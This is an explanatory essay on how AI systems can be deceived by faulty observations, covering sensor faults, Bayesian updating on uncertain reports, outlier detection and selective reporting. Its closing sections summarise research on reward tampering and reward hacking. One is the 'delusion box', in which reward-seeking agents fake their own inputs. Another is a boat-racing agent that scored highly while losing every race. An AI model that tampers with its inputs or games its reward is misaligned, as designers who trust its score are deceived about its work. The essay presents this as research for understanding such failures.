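# Whether an AI system can be deceived by its own observations, and how designers can handle errors in data it treats as objective

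## What an observation is and how it can be wrong

An AI system's observations are all the inputs it uses to form beliefs about the world, including sensor readings, results from software tools, labels on training data, retrieved text, and messages from people or other AI systems. Any of these can be wrong. A system can be certain that it received a particular input and still be mistaken about the world, because receiving a report doesn't make the report true. Its observations can therefore deceive it even when nobody is trying to. For example, a corroded contact in a smoke detector can cause the same false belief as sabotage.

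A program that runs a building might monitor its fire alarm. The state is the actual situation, here whether the room is on fire. The reading is the signal the program receives from the alarm. The belief is the probability the program then gives to a fire. Burnt toast can set off the alarm when there is no fire, and a flat battery can keep it silent during one. The program can also draw too strong a conclusion from an alarm that works exactly as its maker promised, in which case the fault lies in the inference.

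A system links readings to states through an observation model, its assumption about how probable each reading is in each possible state. For the alarm, the model consists of two numbers, the chance that it sounds if there is a fire and the chance that it sounds if there is none. Designers do not always write these numbers down, but a line of code such as "if the alarm is on, there is a fire" implicitly sets the chance of a false alarm to zero.

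Practitioners use "ground truth" to mean either the actual state of the world or data that they treat as an error-free record of it. A fire brigade's list of which past alarms were real fires is ground truth in the second sense, but it matches what actually happened only if nobody filled it in wrongly.

### One alarm, two calculations

Suppose that fires have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that the alarm sounds in 99% of fires and in 1% of cases without a fire. If the alarm sounds, how probable is a fire?

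One way to update is strict conditioning, which treats the content of the observation as certain. The content of a fire alarm is "there is a fire", and the probability of a fire given that there is a fire is 100%, so the program assigns that probability when the alarm sounds. Under the ordinary rules of probability, later evidence cannot lower a probability of 100%, so a camera image of a quiet, empty room will not change it.

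The other way is to condition on what the program actually received, namely that the alarm sounded. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are fires, and the alarm sounds in 99 of them. The other 99,900 are not fires, and the alarm sounds in 999 of those. That makes 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

P(fire | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The alarm raises the probability of a fire ninetyfold, to about 9%, but fires are so rare that most alarms are still false. Both calculations apply the same rule of probability to the same sound, but they differ in which statement the program treats as known.

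Even the 9% rests on two assumptions. The first is that the program registered the sound correctly. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (Munk, Mead and Wood, 2022) points out that classical Bayesian inference takes the observed value as exact. Uncertain evidence calls for other rules. The second assumption is that the observation model is right. If dust has raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the correct answer drops to about 2%, but the program still computes 9%. Its arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the alarm's signal shows that the rate has changed.

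### How readings go wrong

Much of the engineering literature starts from a simple formula for a sensor reading. *Fault Matters* (2019), a paper on fault detection in networked sensors, gives the reading as the true value multiplied by a gain factor, plus an offset and noise. The gain, offset and noise can each cause errors separately, and each kind of error needs a different remedy.

Random noise changes from one reading to the next. If the noise in each reading is independent and centred on zero, the spread of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, so a thousand readings from a thermometer that reads three degrees low will give a very precise average that is still three degrees low. A wrong gain is harder to notice, because a heat detector that registers only half of every rise can look fine in a cool room and fail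 in a burning one. Drift is an error that builds up slowly. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which simulates sensor faults in recordings of structural vibration, notes that earlier drift can leave a bias behind.

A stuck sensor repeats one value whatever happens around it. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on faults in smart homes, defines the fault by a starting point, a duration and a fixed value, which may lie inside or outside the range that people expect. A value inside that range is more dangerous because it looks normal. People would check a bedroom sensor that read 400 degrees, but might not notice a problem with one that read 21 degrees all night. A stale reading has a similar effect because it was once correct but arrived late or with the wrong time attached.

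If the alarm in the calculation above is stuck and sounds permanently, it is exactly as likely to be sounding during a fire as at any other time. Its likelihood ratio (how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false) falls from 99 to 1. The probability of a fire should then stay at 1 in 1,000, but a program that still uses the old observation model will overstate it by a factor of ninety.

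*Tureis* distinguishes fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults in which the sensor keeps running but produces incorrect data. The second kind causes silent errors, which are wrong inputs that arrive in the normal format with no error message. A program can detect a missing value and respond to it, but it can detect a silent error only by using other information it has.

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect forecasting models. They used four real datasets, covering air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic around San Francisco. Each model used 96 hours of history to predict the next 6 or 96 hours. The researchers corrupted the history but not the future values, so that any extra error came from the readings and not from a change in the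 world. They injected eight faults one at a time, including drift, noise, spikes, distorted timing, stuck sensors and missing data, at severities from zero to a deliberately strong level. At full strength, drift reached 0.75 standard deviations and affected up to half of the eligible channels.

Accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted data. Models that did best on clean data could degrade sharply under faults, and the ranking of models could change under the worst fault. Chronos-2, a pretrained model that the researchers used without further training, showed the largest worst-case degradation on the transformer and traffic data. The faults were synthetic, and the researchers chose their upper limits to make datasets comparable, not to match how often or how badly sensors fail in the field. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how much harm to expect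 in a given plant.

### Errors that do not start in the sensor

The offset-and-gain formula describes instrument errors that occur without interference. Someone can also fabricate an input, for example by playing a recording of an alarm into the building's microphone or adding a false line to a maintenance log that the program will later retrieve. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents built on large language models, puts failures of perception inside the agent and attacks by outside adversaries in separate classes of threat. The distinction matters for the observation model because engineers estimate a false-alarm rate, such as the 1% figure, from ordinary operation, and that rate doesn't apply to attacks. An attacker chooses the moment and content of the false alarm, and may choose them because the program will accept them as true.

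A system's own actions can change the channel. Suppose the building program switches on an extractor fan that pulls smoke away from the detector. The detector's reading is accurate for the air around it, but the program wrongly concludes that the room is clear. No component is broken, but the program's observation model was correct only while the fan was off. Windmann and colleagues left such feedback out of their scoring, along with errors in the values to be predicted, to isolate the effect of a corrupted input.

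Errors in those target values, or in labels generally, do a different kind of damage from a faulty detector, which misleads the program about one room on one day. If a worker sorting photographs files a picture of steam under "fire", the mislabelled photograph goes into the answer key, the set of labels or solutions against which developers train or score a model. A model trained on it learns a slightly wrong idea of what fire looks like, and a model that correctly calls the picture steam is marked wrong.

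The last case is an error that all the sources share. Five smoke detectors report a fire because they all run through one control panel with a short circuit, or five websites give the same wrong date because four of them copied the fifth. Engineers say that such errors have a common cause. Each source may have any of the errors described above, but comparing the sources, the usual way to catch those errors, does not help here because the sources agree.

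### Whether any observation is beyond doubt

Because readings can fail in so many ways, a designer might hope to find a class of observations that cannot fail and build everything else on it. In the early 1930s, philosophers in the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to put science on a strictly empirical footing, argued about whether such observations exist. Rudolf Carnap had held that the basic records of observation, which they called "protocol sentences", need no verification. His colleague Otto Neurath disagreed. Carnap replied in *On Protocol Sentences* (1932), where he called the question the core problem of the logic of science.

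In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) argued that records of observations, which he called protocols, can be rejected. He imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that at 3:16 he perceived nothing in the room except a table, and with his right, that he perceived nothing except a bird. Both are proper protocols, but they cannot both be kept. Neurath argued that if a protocol can be rejected for contradicting another, it can also be rejected for contradicting the wider body of laws and records. He also imagined a sorting machine that rings a bell when the protocol sentences people put into it lead to a contradiction. Someone must then either replace the offending sentence or rebuild the machine. For Neurath, it makes no difference whose sentence it is, and if people cling to their own records more stubbornly than to others', that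 is a historical accident.

For Neurath, a complete protocol names the observer and the time and states that a perception took place. A sensor log with a device number and a timestamp has nearly the same form. *Neurath's protocol statements revisited* (2009) reads his proposal as the beginnings of a theory of scientific testimony. On Neurath's view, a database field that nobody may overwrite is a design mistake, because when a contradiction appears, the system has to keep that field and distort everything else to fit it.

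Moritz Schlick thought that this conceded too much. A set of statements can be free of contradiction and entirely false, as a well-made fairy story is, and Neurath's bell would not ring. In *The Foundation of Knowledge*, Schlick (1934) looked for something firmer and found it in what he called confirmations, such as "Here now blue". He argued that nobody can understand "here" and "now" in such a statement without attending to what they point at. Understanding the statement therefore already means checking it, which leaves no room for a mistake.

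Schlick's infallible observations, which he calls confirmations, last only as long as the moment they are about. Once he writes down that M. S. perceived blue on a certain day in April 1934, he has a protocol, which is a hypothesis like any other. The observer may have misdescribed what he saw, by accident or on purpose, the printer may have made an error, or memory may have failed. So although Schlick believed in infallible observations, his view implies that everything an AI system stores is fallible, including the log entry stating that the alarm sounded at 3:16. It is unclear whether a machine has anything like a confirmation, but a designer would gain little from one because it could not be stored.

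Schlick and Neurath disagree about the shared falsehood. Schlick imagined that every book and every teacher agreed with one another and contradicted his own observations. He would keep his observations: "What I see, I see!" Neurath would allow discarding them. Neither answer applies neatly to one smoke detector that disagrees with five others, because a detector's output is a record, not an experience. Schlick's remark about widely reported facts is more useful. He says people rightly accept such facts without checking them because they know how the reports come about, not because many people agree.

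In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. One form of the myth is the idea that people know some facts without inference, that knowing these facts presupposes no other knowledge, and that they settle all other factual disputes. Sellars accepted that someone can know a thing by looking, without inferring it, but he denied that such knowledge must therefore presuppose no other knowledge. Observation reports resemble statements that are true by definition, but he thought it hasty to conclude from this that a report is true because it is made according to the rules of language.

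The alarm illustrates his argument. A program may go straight from the sound to a belief about fire, with no visible reasoning. But the sound supports that belief only because alarms are reliable, which the observation model expresses as 99% and 1%. Similarly, a "verified" tag on a dataset is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and the designer may be wrong about how reliable that process was.

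Designers can still hold some data fixed for a purpose, such as scoring two models on the same test. Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. Such sailors leave most of the hull alone at any given time, but they need to be able to reach every part of it eventually. Similarly, designers need a way to reopen closed entries in a dataset. They also need a record of each entry's provenance (where it came from and how people or programs processed it), so that whoever reopens it knows what to check.

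## How to update beliefs on an unreliable observation

Strict conditioning on a fallible report is a serious design error because, as with the fire alarm, no later evidence can lower the resulting probability of 1. The reason lies in Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, ¬H its denial and E any later observation. Bayes' rule sets the new probability of H to

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | ¬H) P(¬H)]

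If P(H) is 1, then P(¬H) is 0, so the second term in the denominator is 0. The numerator and denominator are then equal, and the result is 1 for any E that could occur if H were true. If E could not occur under H, the numerator and denominator are both 0 and the result is undefined.

The rule is easier to follow in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A claim with a probability of 0.999 has odds of 999 to 1, so one observation that is a thousand times more probable if the claim is false brings the odds down to about even. If the probability is 0.999999, the same correction requires a factor of a million. If it is 1, the odds are infinite and no finite factor changes them, so a system can slowly correct a belief it is very confident in, but not one it is certain of.

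According to *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 2013), one limit of Bayes' theorem as a way of changing beliefs is that each new piece of evidence must be a yes or no about a statement the system already has a probability for. Accepting the evidence settles that statement and its negation permanently. Wang points out that a system that learns only in this way, and has a finite set of statements, can accept fewer new facts than half the number of statements in the set.

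A probability of 0 is just as permanent, and designers often introduce one by accident. If a sensor never failed during 200 days of testing, a simple frequency table gives it a failure probability of 0, so the system can never conclude that the sensor has failed. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (Marchetti and Antonucci, 2018) gives the example of a model that assigns a traffic light zero probability of being yellow. Later evidence can shift probability between green and red, but yellow stays at 0.

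### Two rules for an uncertain report

Suppose the prior probability of a fire is 0.001, and a monitoring service reports that it is "90% sure" there is one. Strict conditioning does not apply because the report is not certain. Two other commonly used rules give very different answers.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed the older one in 1965. His standard example was an observation by candlelight, where someone sees a colour without being certain which colour it is. Let E be the event that the report is about, and q the probability that E should have after the report. Jeffrey's rule sets the probability of any other claim H to

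P′(H) = q P(H | E) + (1 − q) P(H | ¬E)

The system calculates the probability of H if E is true and if E is false, then averages the two with weights q and 1 − q. Strict conditioning is the special case in which q is 1. When H is the fire itself, H and E are the same event, so the new probability is q, which is 0.9.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed the other rule, virtual evidence, in 1988. It treats the report as the output of an imaginary extra sensor and asks how much more probable that output is if E is true than if E is false. Calling this likelihood ratio λ, the rule is

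P′(H) = [λ P(H and E) + P(H and ¬E)] / [λ P(E) + P(¬E)]

If "90% sure" means a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, the probability of a fire becomes

(9 × 0.001) / (9 × 0.001 + 0.999) ≈ 0.009

Jeffrey's rule therefore gives a probability a hundred times higher than virtual evidence does, from the same prior and report. This is because Jeffrey's rule replaces the prior probability of E with the reported one, while virtual evidence multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the report. With a prior of 0.5, the two rules would give the same probability.

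The two rules also treat sequences of reports differently. The table applies both to the fire example. It treats "50% sure" as a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and "20% sure" as 1 to 4, and assumes that separate reports rest on separate evidence.

| Reports received | Jeffrey's rule | Virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "50% sure" | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| "90% sure" | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| "90% sure", twice | 0.9 | 0.075 |
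| "90% sure", then "20% sure" | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| "20% sure", then "90% sure" | 0.9 | 0.002 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, a report that is only "50% sure" of a fire raises the probability of one five-hundredfold, a second report that agrees changes nothing, and the last report determines the final probability. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows that the order of updates generally matters under Jeffrey's rule but not under Pearl's rule, which uses virtual evidence. Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correcting a belief and Pearl's as improving it. In his example, 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease, and Pearl's gives 3%.

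Any update by one rule can be rewritten as an update by the other, and the conversion is a useful check on a design. According to Marchetti and Antonucci, the likelihoods that reproduce a Jeffrey update are proportional to each state's new probability divided by its old one. In the fire example, these are 0.9/0.001 for fire and 0.1/0.999 for no fire, a ratio of about 9,000 to 1. A program that adopts "90% sure" as its own probability of fire therefore treats the report as about 9,000 times more probable in a fire than without one, a figure few fire sensors could support.

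### Which rule a report calls for

The choice depends on whether the reported number already takes the prior into account. Suppose the monitoring service knows how rare fires are in this building, and there is a fire in 90% of the cases when it reports "90% sure". The program should then adopt 0.9, because multiplying by the prior again would count the rarity of fires twice.

Suppose instead that the service runs an image classifier whose developers trained it on equal numbers of pictures with and without fire. Its score of 0.9 is then the probability of fire if half of all rooms were burning. The prior odds would be even in that case, so odds of 9 to 1 after seeing the picture mean a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1. Virtual evidence is therefore the right rule, and the probability of fire in a real building is 0.009.

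Munk and colleagues turn this distinction into a guideline. They recommend Jeffrey's rule when the report gives a probability distribution for the quantity itself, based on evidence outside the model. They recommend virtual evidence when the report states how strongly the evidence favours one value over another. When a distribution holds only under one particular value of the hidden cause, they recommend distributional evidence, which treats the whole distribution as the observation. They present these recommendations as their own view of how to read such statements, not as theorems. They add that physicists often attach an error to a measurement without specifying how that error relates to the process that produced the data, and that virtual evidence seems to be overused.

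One of their experiments shows how misinterpreting a measurement's uncertainty can distort the result. A student drops a ball from a height of 1 metre to measure gravity, and the stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds. A perfect measurement would have been about 0.45 seconds. The student allows an error of 0.03 seconds in the true time and another 0.005 seconds for physics that the formula leaves out, such as air resistance. The researchers stipulated that the 0.03 described the true time given the stopwatch reading, which makes Jeffrey's rule correct. Virtual evidence gave a somewhat different answer that still comfortably included the real value of 9.81 m/s². Distributional evidence treated "0.43 ± 0.03" as if the student had timed many slightly different drops exactly. This made its estimate so overconfident that it gave the real value a probability close to zero.

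In another experiment, where all the distributions were normal, the three methods gave very different answers for one set of spreads and indistinguishable answers for another. The researchers decided in advance which interpretation was correct, so the experiments measure the harm of misinterpreting a report. They don't show how to interpret a real report whose author didn't specify which meaning was intended.

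Munk and colleagues show that Jeffrey's rule can contradict the model it is applied to, because the probabilities a source reports, averaged over all its reports, must equal the prior. If fires occur in 1 case in 1,000, a source whose "90% sure" is literally correct can give that report in at most 1 case in 900. A service that sends it every week about a building with no fires is not reporting the probability of a fire, even if its makers call the number a probability.

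The same check works for measurements. Suppose a room's temperature has a prior mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the thermometer's datasheet gives an error of ±2. If that meant "the true temperature is spread around the reading with a standard deviation of 2", the readings would give the program no information, because its uncertainty was already 2 degrees. Munk and colleagues prove a condition that rules out this interpretation unless the centre of the reported distribution is the same for every reading. The ±2 has to describe how readings scatter around the true temperature. A reading of 24 then moves the estimate to 22, halfway between the prior mean and the reading.

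When the strength of a report is itself uncertain, Marchetti and Antonucci replace each likelihood with an interval. Their example is a knee test tried on 40 patients, which was positive for 17 of the 23 with a torn ligament and 3 of the 17 without. If a patient's prior probability of a torn ligament is 20%, treating those fractions as exact gives 51% after a positive test. Intervals that allow for the small sample give an upper bound of 53%. The paper prints the lower bound as one third, but its own intervals give 44%. Using a range like this stops a program from treating a reliability figure based on a few dozen cases as exact.

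### Allowing for a broken sensor

So far the thermometer has been noisy but working. Suppose it now reads 60. If the program's observation model contains only ordinary error, with a standard deviation of 2, its estimate is again halfway between the prior and the reading, at 40 degrees. It also reports the same uncertainty as it would after a reading of 20, about 1.4 degrees, because in this model the uncertainty does not depend on the reading. The program therefore assigns high confidence to an estimate that neither the prior nor the sensor supports.

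The remedy is to give the program a second explanation for the reading. Suppose that 1% of readings are faulty, and that a faulty reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 degrees, whatever the real temperature. For a reading r, the probability of a fault is

P(fault | r) = (0.01 × 0.01) / [0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × N(r)]

In the numerator, one 0.01 is the prior probability of a fault and the other is the density of a faulty reading, 0.01 per degree. N(r) is the density of r for a working sensor. Readings from a working sensor have a mean of 20 and a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, the sum of the variances of the temperature and the error, so their standard deviation is about 2.8. The program then averages the estimates for a working and a faulty sensor, weighting each by the probability of that case. The estimate is halfway between 20 and the reading if the sensor works, and stays at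 20 if it is faulty, because a faulty reading carries no information about the temperature.

| Reading | Estimate without fault hypothesis | Probability of a fault | Estimate with fault hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22 | 0.2% | 22.0 |
| 28 | 24 | 4% | 23.8 |
| 30 | 25 | 27% | 23.6 |
| 32 | 26 | 85% | 20.9 |
| 60 | 40 | almost 100% | 20.0 |

A reading of 60 is 14 standard deviations from what a working sensor should produce, so the program rejects it and keeps its estimate at 20. Past a certain point, a more extreme reading moves the estimate less. The program gives a reading of 24 a fault probability of about 0.2%, so it accepts that reading almost completely. If the sensor is broken and the room is at 20, the estimate is wrong by 2 degrees, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

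The method therefore catches only errors that produce implausible readings. In this example, a fault is the more probable explanation only for readings below about 9 or above about 31. Faulty readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so roughly a fifth of them go undetected, even though the fault model is exactly right. Drift and small biases produce readings close to the true value, so a larger share of these errors would go undetected. Likewise, the method catches false results from software tools only when they are implausible.

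The program can also reject a correct reading, as it does if the room really is at 60 degrees because it is on fire. Its prior effectively ruled out a temperature that far from 20, so a broken sensor was the only explanation available. A designer who cares about fires has to include fire as a third explanation, with its own probability, and one reading may then not be enough to tell a fire from a sensor fault.

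*Data analysis recipes (2010)*, a guide to fitting models to data, states the general principle that a model must be able to generate the bad data points as well as the good ones. The guide gives each point a prior probability of being bad, which also penalises rejecting points. Without that penalty, a fit could improve by discarding any data that disagreed with it. The guide notes that its bell-shaped distribution for bad points must be wrong in detail, and recommends a better-founded one wherever the analyst has it.

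Fusion researchers now use this approach to process measurements automatically. *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes fitting curves of temperature and density inside KSTAR, a South Korean fusion device. Stray laser light or a weak signal can corrupt a channel's measurement without changing its stated error. Ordinary least-squares fitting treats every stated error as exact, so one or two bad points can distort the whole curve. People used to remove such points by hand, which is impractical for thousands of time slices and hard to reproduce. By default, the new method assumes that 0.3% of measurements are bad and gives those a much wider error. It also stores the probability that each channel's measurement was an outlier. In the published examples, the method reduced the weight of contaminated points and kept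 plausible curves. Checking that a curve is plausible is a weaker test than comparing it with a known temperature, because it would miss an error that happened to fit a reasonable curve.

Dereszynski and Dietterich (2012), in *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams*, could compare their method with an expert's labels. They worked with twelve air-temperature sensors in an experimental forest in Oregon that each took a reading every 15 minutes. Every time they met the expert who cleaned the data, they learned of a new kind of fault, so they stopped trying to list them. Instead, they built a careful model of normal temperatures and one very broad model of a broken sensor, and the program classified the sensor's condition on a four-level scale from "very good" to "very bad".

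The program was better at detecting errors that looked stranger. In the example shown, it caught every reading of −6999.9 degrees, which the data logger records when the voltage is out of range. When a sensor lost its sun shield and read about 5 degrees too high in sunshine, the program flagged the unnaturally fast rises and falls but sometimes missed the afternoon peak, where the temperature was wrong but steady. It missed most of the errors when someone had swapped the cables of two neighbouring sensors, whose readings normally differ by a fraction of a degree.

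The program found 77% of the readings that the expert had marked as bad and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. The researchers had extended confirmed detections by up to two days in each direction; without that step, the program found 55%. Only 38% of the readings it flagged were bad according to the expert, mostly because many sensors had hardly any faults in a given year, while 5% of some 35,000 good readings is about 1,750 false alarms. The expert also tended to mark a whole stretch as bad when only part of it was, so these figures partly measure how well the program matched that habit.

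### True observations that mislead

A system can form a false belief from an accurate observation if it ignores how it came to receive that observation. The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case. A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows a goat. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to door 2.

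If the contestant conditions only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 are left with a probability of 1/2 each, and switching makes no difference. But the contestant has learned more than that. The host never opens the chosen door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and suppose he picks one at random. Then

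P(car behind 1 | host opens 3) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

and door 2 has the remaining 2/3. The goat behind door 3 was real, and the error came from treating "the host showed me that the car is not behind door 3" as equivalent to "the car is not behind door 3".

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) distinguish a naive space, which lists only the possible states of the world, from a sophisticated space, which also lists what the observer would be told in each state. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer. Conditioning in the naive space is a shortcut that gives the same answer only if the report is equally likely in every state consistent with it, a requirement statisticians call "coarsening at random". The Monty Hall host violates this requirement. After the player picks door 1, he opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is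 behind door 2, but with probability 1/2 if it is behind door 1.

No other rule for choosing which door to open would make the shortcut correct in every case. Suppose the host always opens door 3 when he can. The answer of 1/2 is then correct whenever he opens door 3, but if he opens door 2, the car must be behind door 3, and the shortcut still gives 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the requirement is certain to hold, whatever the probabilities, only when the possible reports do not overlap, so that each state of the world can lead to just one report. *Robust Probability Updating (2015)* makes the same point with a die. Someone reveals either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, and chooses at random between them when both are true. After the first report, naive conditioning puts the probability of a 3 at 1/4. The correct figure is 1/6, because half of all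 3s lead to the other report.

True records can mislead when someone selects which ones to send. Say a good smoke detector passes a test 99% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, and a supplier sends the building program three genuine records of passed tests. If those were the only tests, they favour a good detector by (0.99/0.5)³, or nearly 8 to 1. But if the supplier ran ten tests and sends three passes whenever it has at least three, a bad detector will yield them about 95% of the time, and a good one practically always. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the records are almost no evidence that the detector is good, even though each one is true and checking it would confirm that.

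Jeffrey's rule does not avoid the problem. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it needs a similar condition, under which all states within a category covered by the report must have the same chance of producing that report. A system cannot detect the selection from its reports alone, because any pattern of reports is compatible with harmless selection, according to a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that Grünwald and Halpern discuss in the longer version of their paper. To detect it, the system needs information about the sender's procedure or some knowledge of the states behind the reports.

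The simplest protection is to choose the question before anyone can see the answer. Grünwald and Halpern describe a process that always satisfies the condition: a sensor is chosen by a method unrelated to the state of the world, and it then reports whatever it finds. The program could pick three tests at random, say 2, 5 and 9, and ask the supplier for their results, whether or not the detector passed. Three passes would then be worth the full 8 to 1.

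### One stuck reading counted many times

A stuck sensor exploits a different assumption, that each new reading brings new evidence. Suppose that the room is at 20 degrees and the thermometer is stuck at 24. One reading moves the program's estimate to 22. If the program treats the errors of later readings as independent, then after n readings its estimate and standard deviation are

estimate = (20 + 24n) / (n + 1), standard deviation = 2 / √(n + 1)

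After 9 readings the estimate is 23.6, with a standard deviation of 0.63. After 99 readings, about a day's worth at one every 15 minutes, it is 23.96, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true temperature is then almost 20 standard deviations from the estimate. The program is still not formally certain, but correcting it would take about as many good readings as it has received bad ones.

The fault hypothesis does not help if the program applies it to each reading separately. The first reading of 24 had a fault probability of about 0.2%. As the erroneous readings pull the estimate towards 24, later readings of 24 look more normal, and by the hundredth the fault probability has fallen to about 0.05%.

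The mistake lies in the square root. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the average of n readings is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As readings arrive, the variance shrinks towards zero if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but stays at σ² if the sensor is stuck (ρ = 1). A hundred readings with the same error should count as one, so the estimate should have stayed at 22. Wang traces this kind of mistake to the way probabilities store information. When two pieces of evidence bear on the same claim, the right conclusion depends on whether one already contains the other. A single number such as 0.9 doesn't show what evidence it was based on, so the program has to store that information separately.

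It can also treat a fault as a condition that lasts. Dereszynski and Dietterich made the sensor's condition at each step depend on its condition 15 minutes earlier, because a working or faulty sensor tends to stay that way. One of their sensors spent about three weeks under snow, recording a nearly constant −2 degrees. Each of its roughly 2,000 readings was in the normal format and believable for a mountain winter, but together they showed almost none of the daily rise and fall expected in air temperature. A sensor mounted a metre higher on the same tower still showed a daily cycle, though a weaker one.

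A long run of identical values suggests that a sensor is stuck, provided that a working sensor's readings would vary. Suppose the thermometer's error of 2 degrees varies independently from reading to reading, and it records tenths of a degree. A working sensor then has at most about a 1 in 50 chance of producing any particular value, whereas a stuck one is sure to repeat itself. Each repeat multiplies the odds that the sensor is stuck by at least 50. Even if the initial probability that it is stuck is only 1 in 10,000, three repeats raise it above 90%. The calculation depends heavily on how the device records its values. If it rounds to whole degrees, a working sensor may repeat itself up to one time in five, and each repeat may then multiply the odds by only 5.

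## Agents whose actions change what they observe

A stuck thermometer gives the building program the same reading whatever the program does. Other errors depend on the program's choices. For example, running its extractor fan can draw smoke away from the detector. An agent (a system that chooses actions as well as forming beliefs) can cause its own errors either by altering its inputs so that they no longer reflect the world, or by avoiding actions that would have shown it was wrong.

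Much of the work on these errors is mathematical and deals with reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The reward is an input to the agent, so it is an observation and can be wrong like any other.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device, the "delusion box", that gives an agent complete control over its inputs. They split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world its designers care about, and the box, through which every observation passes. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that determines how the box turns that environment's output into the agent's observations. At the start, the box passes everything on unchanged.

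Ring and Orseau asked whether four agents would use the box, assuming that each had already explored enough to think the box probably exists. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected value. They differ only in what they try to maximise and how they weigh the future. No computer could run such an agent, but it is useful for studying what even an ideal agent would do.

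The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

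p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns an average of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent receives a value of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this value halves with every step of delay. It can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If the fake takes 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the box is the better choice when its probability of working exceeds 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every input it predicts correctly. It makes many errors in a complicated world but none when the box repeats one symbol, so it uses the box too.

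The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out possible environments by making the total prior probability of those still consistent with its history as small as possible. Because the agent wrote the box's program, it can learn at most from the box's output that the world contains a box. Many possible environments contain one and differ only in what lies behind it. The agent can tell these apart only by observing real outputs from the inner environment. Using the box cuts off those outputs, so the agent has no reason to keep using it.

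Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they distinguish from theorems and proofs. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is the most limited. They argue only that an ideal version, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. That does not follow from its resistance to the box, since an agent that seeks only information has no reason to do the job its designers built it for.

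None of the agents has a false belief about the box, because each knows what program it wrote. The reward-seeking agent can change only its reward and keep an accurate picture of the world, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer observe the world. In all three cases, a designer who treats the agent's score as a measure of its work is the person most likely to be deceived.

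### Observed and true rewards

An agent does not need a delusion box to receive a false reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled rewards that may be wrong for any reason, including software bugs, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering. Each state s has a true reward, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function C links them:

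observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The corruption function changes every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in the other rooms. They also cite a real case from 2016, in which Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

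Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. An agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret across the worlds the designers consider possible.

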